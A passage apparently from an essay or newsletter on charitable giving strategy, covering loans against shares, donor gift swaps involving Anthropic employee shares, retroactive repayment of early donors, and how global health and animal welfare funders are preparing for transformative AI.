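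But if the shares fall by half, she has to sell twice as many to repay the loan. Lock-up agreements usually stop insiders from using their shares as security, so the lender may have only her promise to repay. She also can't use money in a donor-advised fund to repay a personal loan, because that money already belongs to a charity.

Donors who support different causes can trade a gift now for a gift later. Suppose Grace, who usually funds global health, has $100,000 in cash. She gives it to an AI safety group now, and Eli, who works at Anthropic, promises $120,000 to her favourite health charity next year. Both do better by their own standards if Eli thinks AI safety money is urgent and Grace doesn't mind waiting. But Grace can't recover her gift if Eli changes his mind or his shares crash. If she values money next year as much as money now, she should agree only if she thinks the chance that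 he will pay is above 83%.

A share swap reduces this problem by having a charity hold both donors' money. One proposal for Anthropic's staff, drafted when the company's valuation was about $60 billion, worked like this:

1. Alice, an employee, gives the charity $25,000 in shares, and Anthropic adds $75,000 in shares.
2. Dave, an outside donor, gives the same charity $100,000 in cash.
3. Alice recommends where the cash goes and sends it immediately to MATS, which trains researchers.
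4. Dave waits until the charity can sell the shares, then recommends where the proceeds go.

The example assumed that the shares would be worth five times as much by 2028, leaving Dave with $500,000 to give. Anthropic is now worth about $1.4 trillion, about 23 times what it was then. New shares have diluted older ones, so $100,000 in shares might have become $1.5–2 million. AI safety funding roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. If a dollar now does a third as much good, Dave's later gift would do about as much good as $500,000–700,000 given in 2025, at least five times as much as Alice's. The swap would have been a poor deal for Alice, unless her gift helped MATS grow enough to make up the difference. But if Anthropic had failed, she would have done much better than Dave.

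The plan had serious legal problems. Employees of a private company usually need its permission to transfer shares, and Anthropic showed little interest in the plan and made other arrangements for its staff's giving. Once Alice and Dave had given, the charity would have owned everything and they could only have advised it. Neither could have forced the other or the charity to follow the agreement. Lawyers would also have had to check that neither donor got a personal benefit, since that could cost them their tax deductions, and that the charity wasn't in effect selling Dave an investment.

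The listing has made such swaps less useful. Dave can now buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq without trusting anyone, and Alice will soon be able to sell hers. Swaps could still help employees of OpenAI and other private companies, if those companies agree.

Large funders could also repay a project's first donors. For example, four donors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, whose staff later joined Resolution. If only one early grant in ten turns out this well, a funder would have to repay ten times the original gift to cover the nine failures. For Timaeus, that would be $1.43 million, less than 1% of Resolution's $160 million grant. Early donors could then use the money to start more groups.

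The repayment would have to go into a charitable account, since the donors had already given the money away and may have taken a tax deduction for it. A bigger drawback is that early donors hoping for repayment would look for groups that Coefficient Giving was likely to want to fund, and would lose some of the independence that made their money valuable.

### Other causes

Effective altruism's donors also support global health and animal welfare, and some think these causes should plan for transformative AI arriving soon. One grantmaker who works on alternatives to meat argues that AI has at least an even chance of transforming the world within six years, and that funders outside AI act as if it won't. The grantmaker compares this with 2023 and 2024, when most global health and climate donors didn't plan for Donald Trump's return to office, though the odds were about even, and were unprepared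 when his government closed USAID, the US foreign aid agency, and scrapped most of a large climate law.

A reader replied that a grantmaker who believes AI will arrive this soon should consider leaving to work on AI instead. The grantmaker agreed that people should consider it, but thought few would fund AI safety as well as someone who had spent years in the field. Another objection was that a grantmaker's work in another cause might harm AI safety by attracting donors who would otherwise fund it. That is a difficult trade-off for someone who cares equally about both causes, but it gives her no reason to plan badly while she stays in her current job.

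The same tests lead to different conclusions within these causes. A donor can't postpone paying for a malaria net, because a child who dies in 2027 won't benefit from any wealth that AI creates later. Research on growing meat from cells may be easier to postpone if AI systems can soon do much of it cheaply. Laws that protect farm animals take years to pass and could shape what companies do with new technology, so they may be worth funding early.

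Some funders have begun to adapt. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 431* announced the Falcon Fund, which offers early-stage animal welfare grants of $25,000 to $150,000 in under a week and is particularly interested in how AI will affect animals. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team warned that there may be little time to reduce the risk of engineered pandemics because AI and biotechnology are advancing quickly. The team expected to give more than $100 million this year and had already given more than $150 million by early September.

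Animal charities are preparing for Anthropic's money with some caution. KSL reports that Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. He also thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too much on one funder, and he sees a large role for midsize donors.

GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly. One was phones, which people need to receive the money. GiveDirectly offers them for about $15 each, usually taken out of the first payment, and this year it raised investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more. Even if a million new recipients all needed one, the phones would cost about $15 million. The supply chain would help GiveDirectly reach people faster whether the next large gift comes from an Anthropic employee or someone else.
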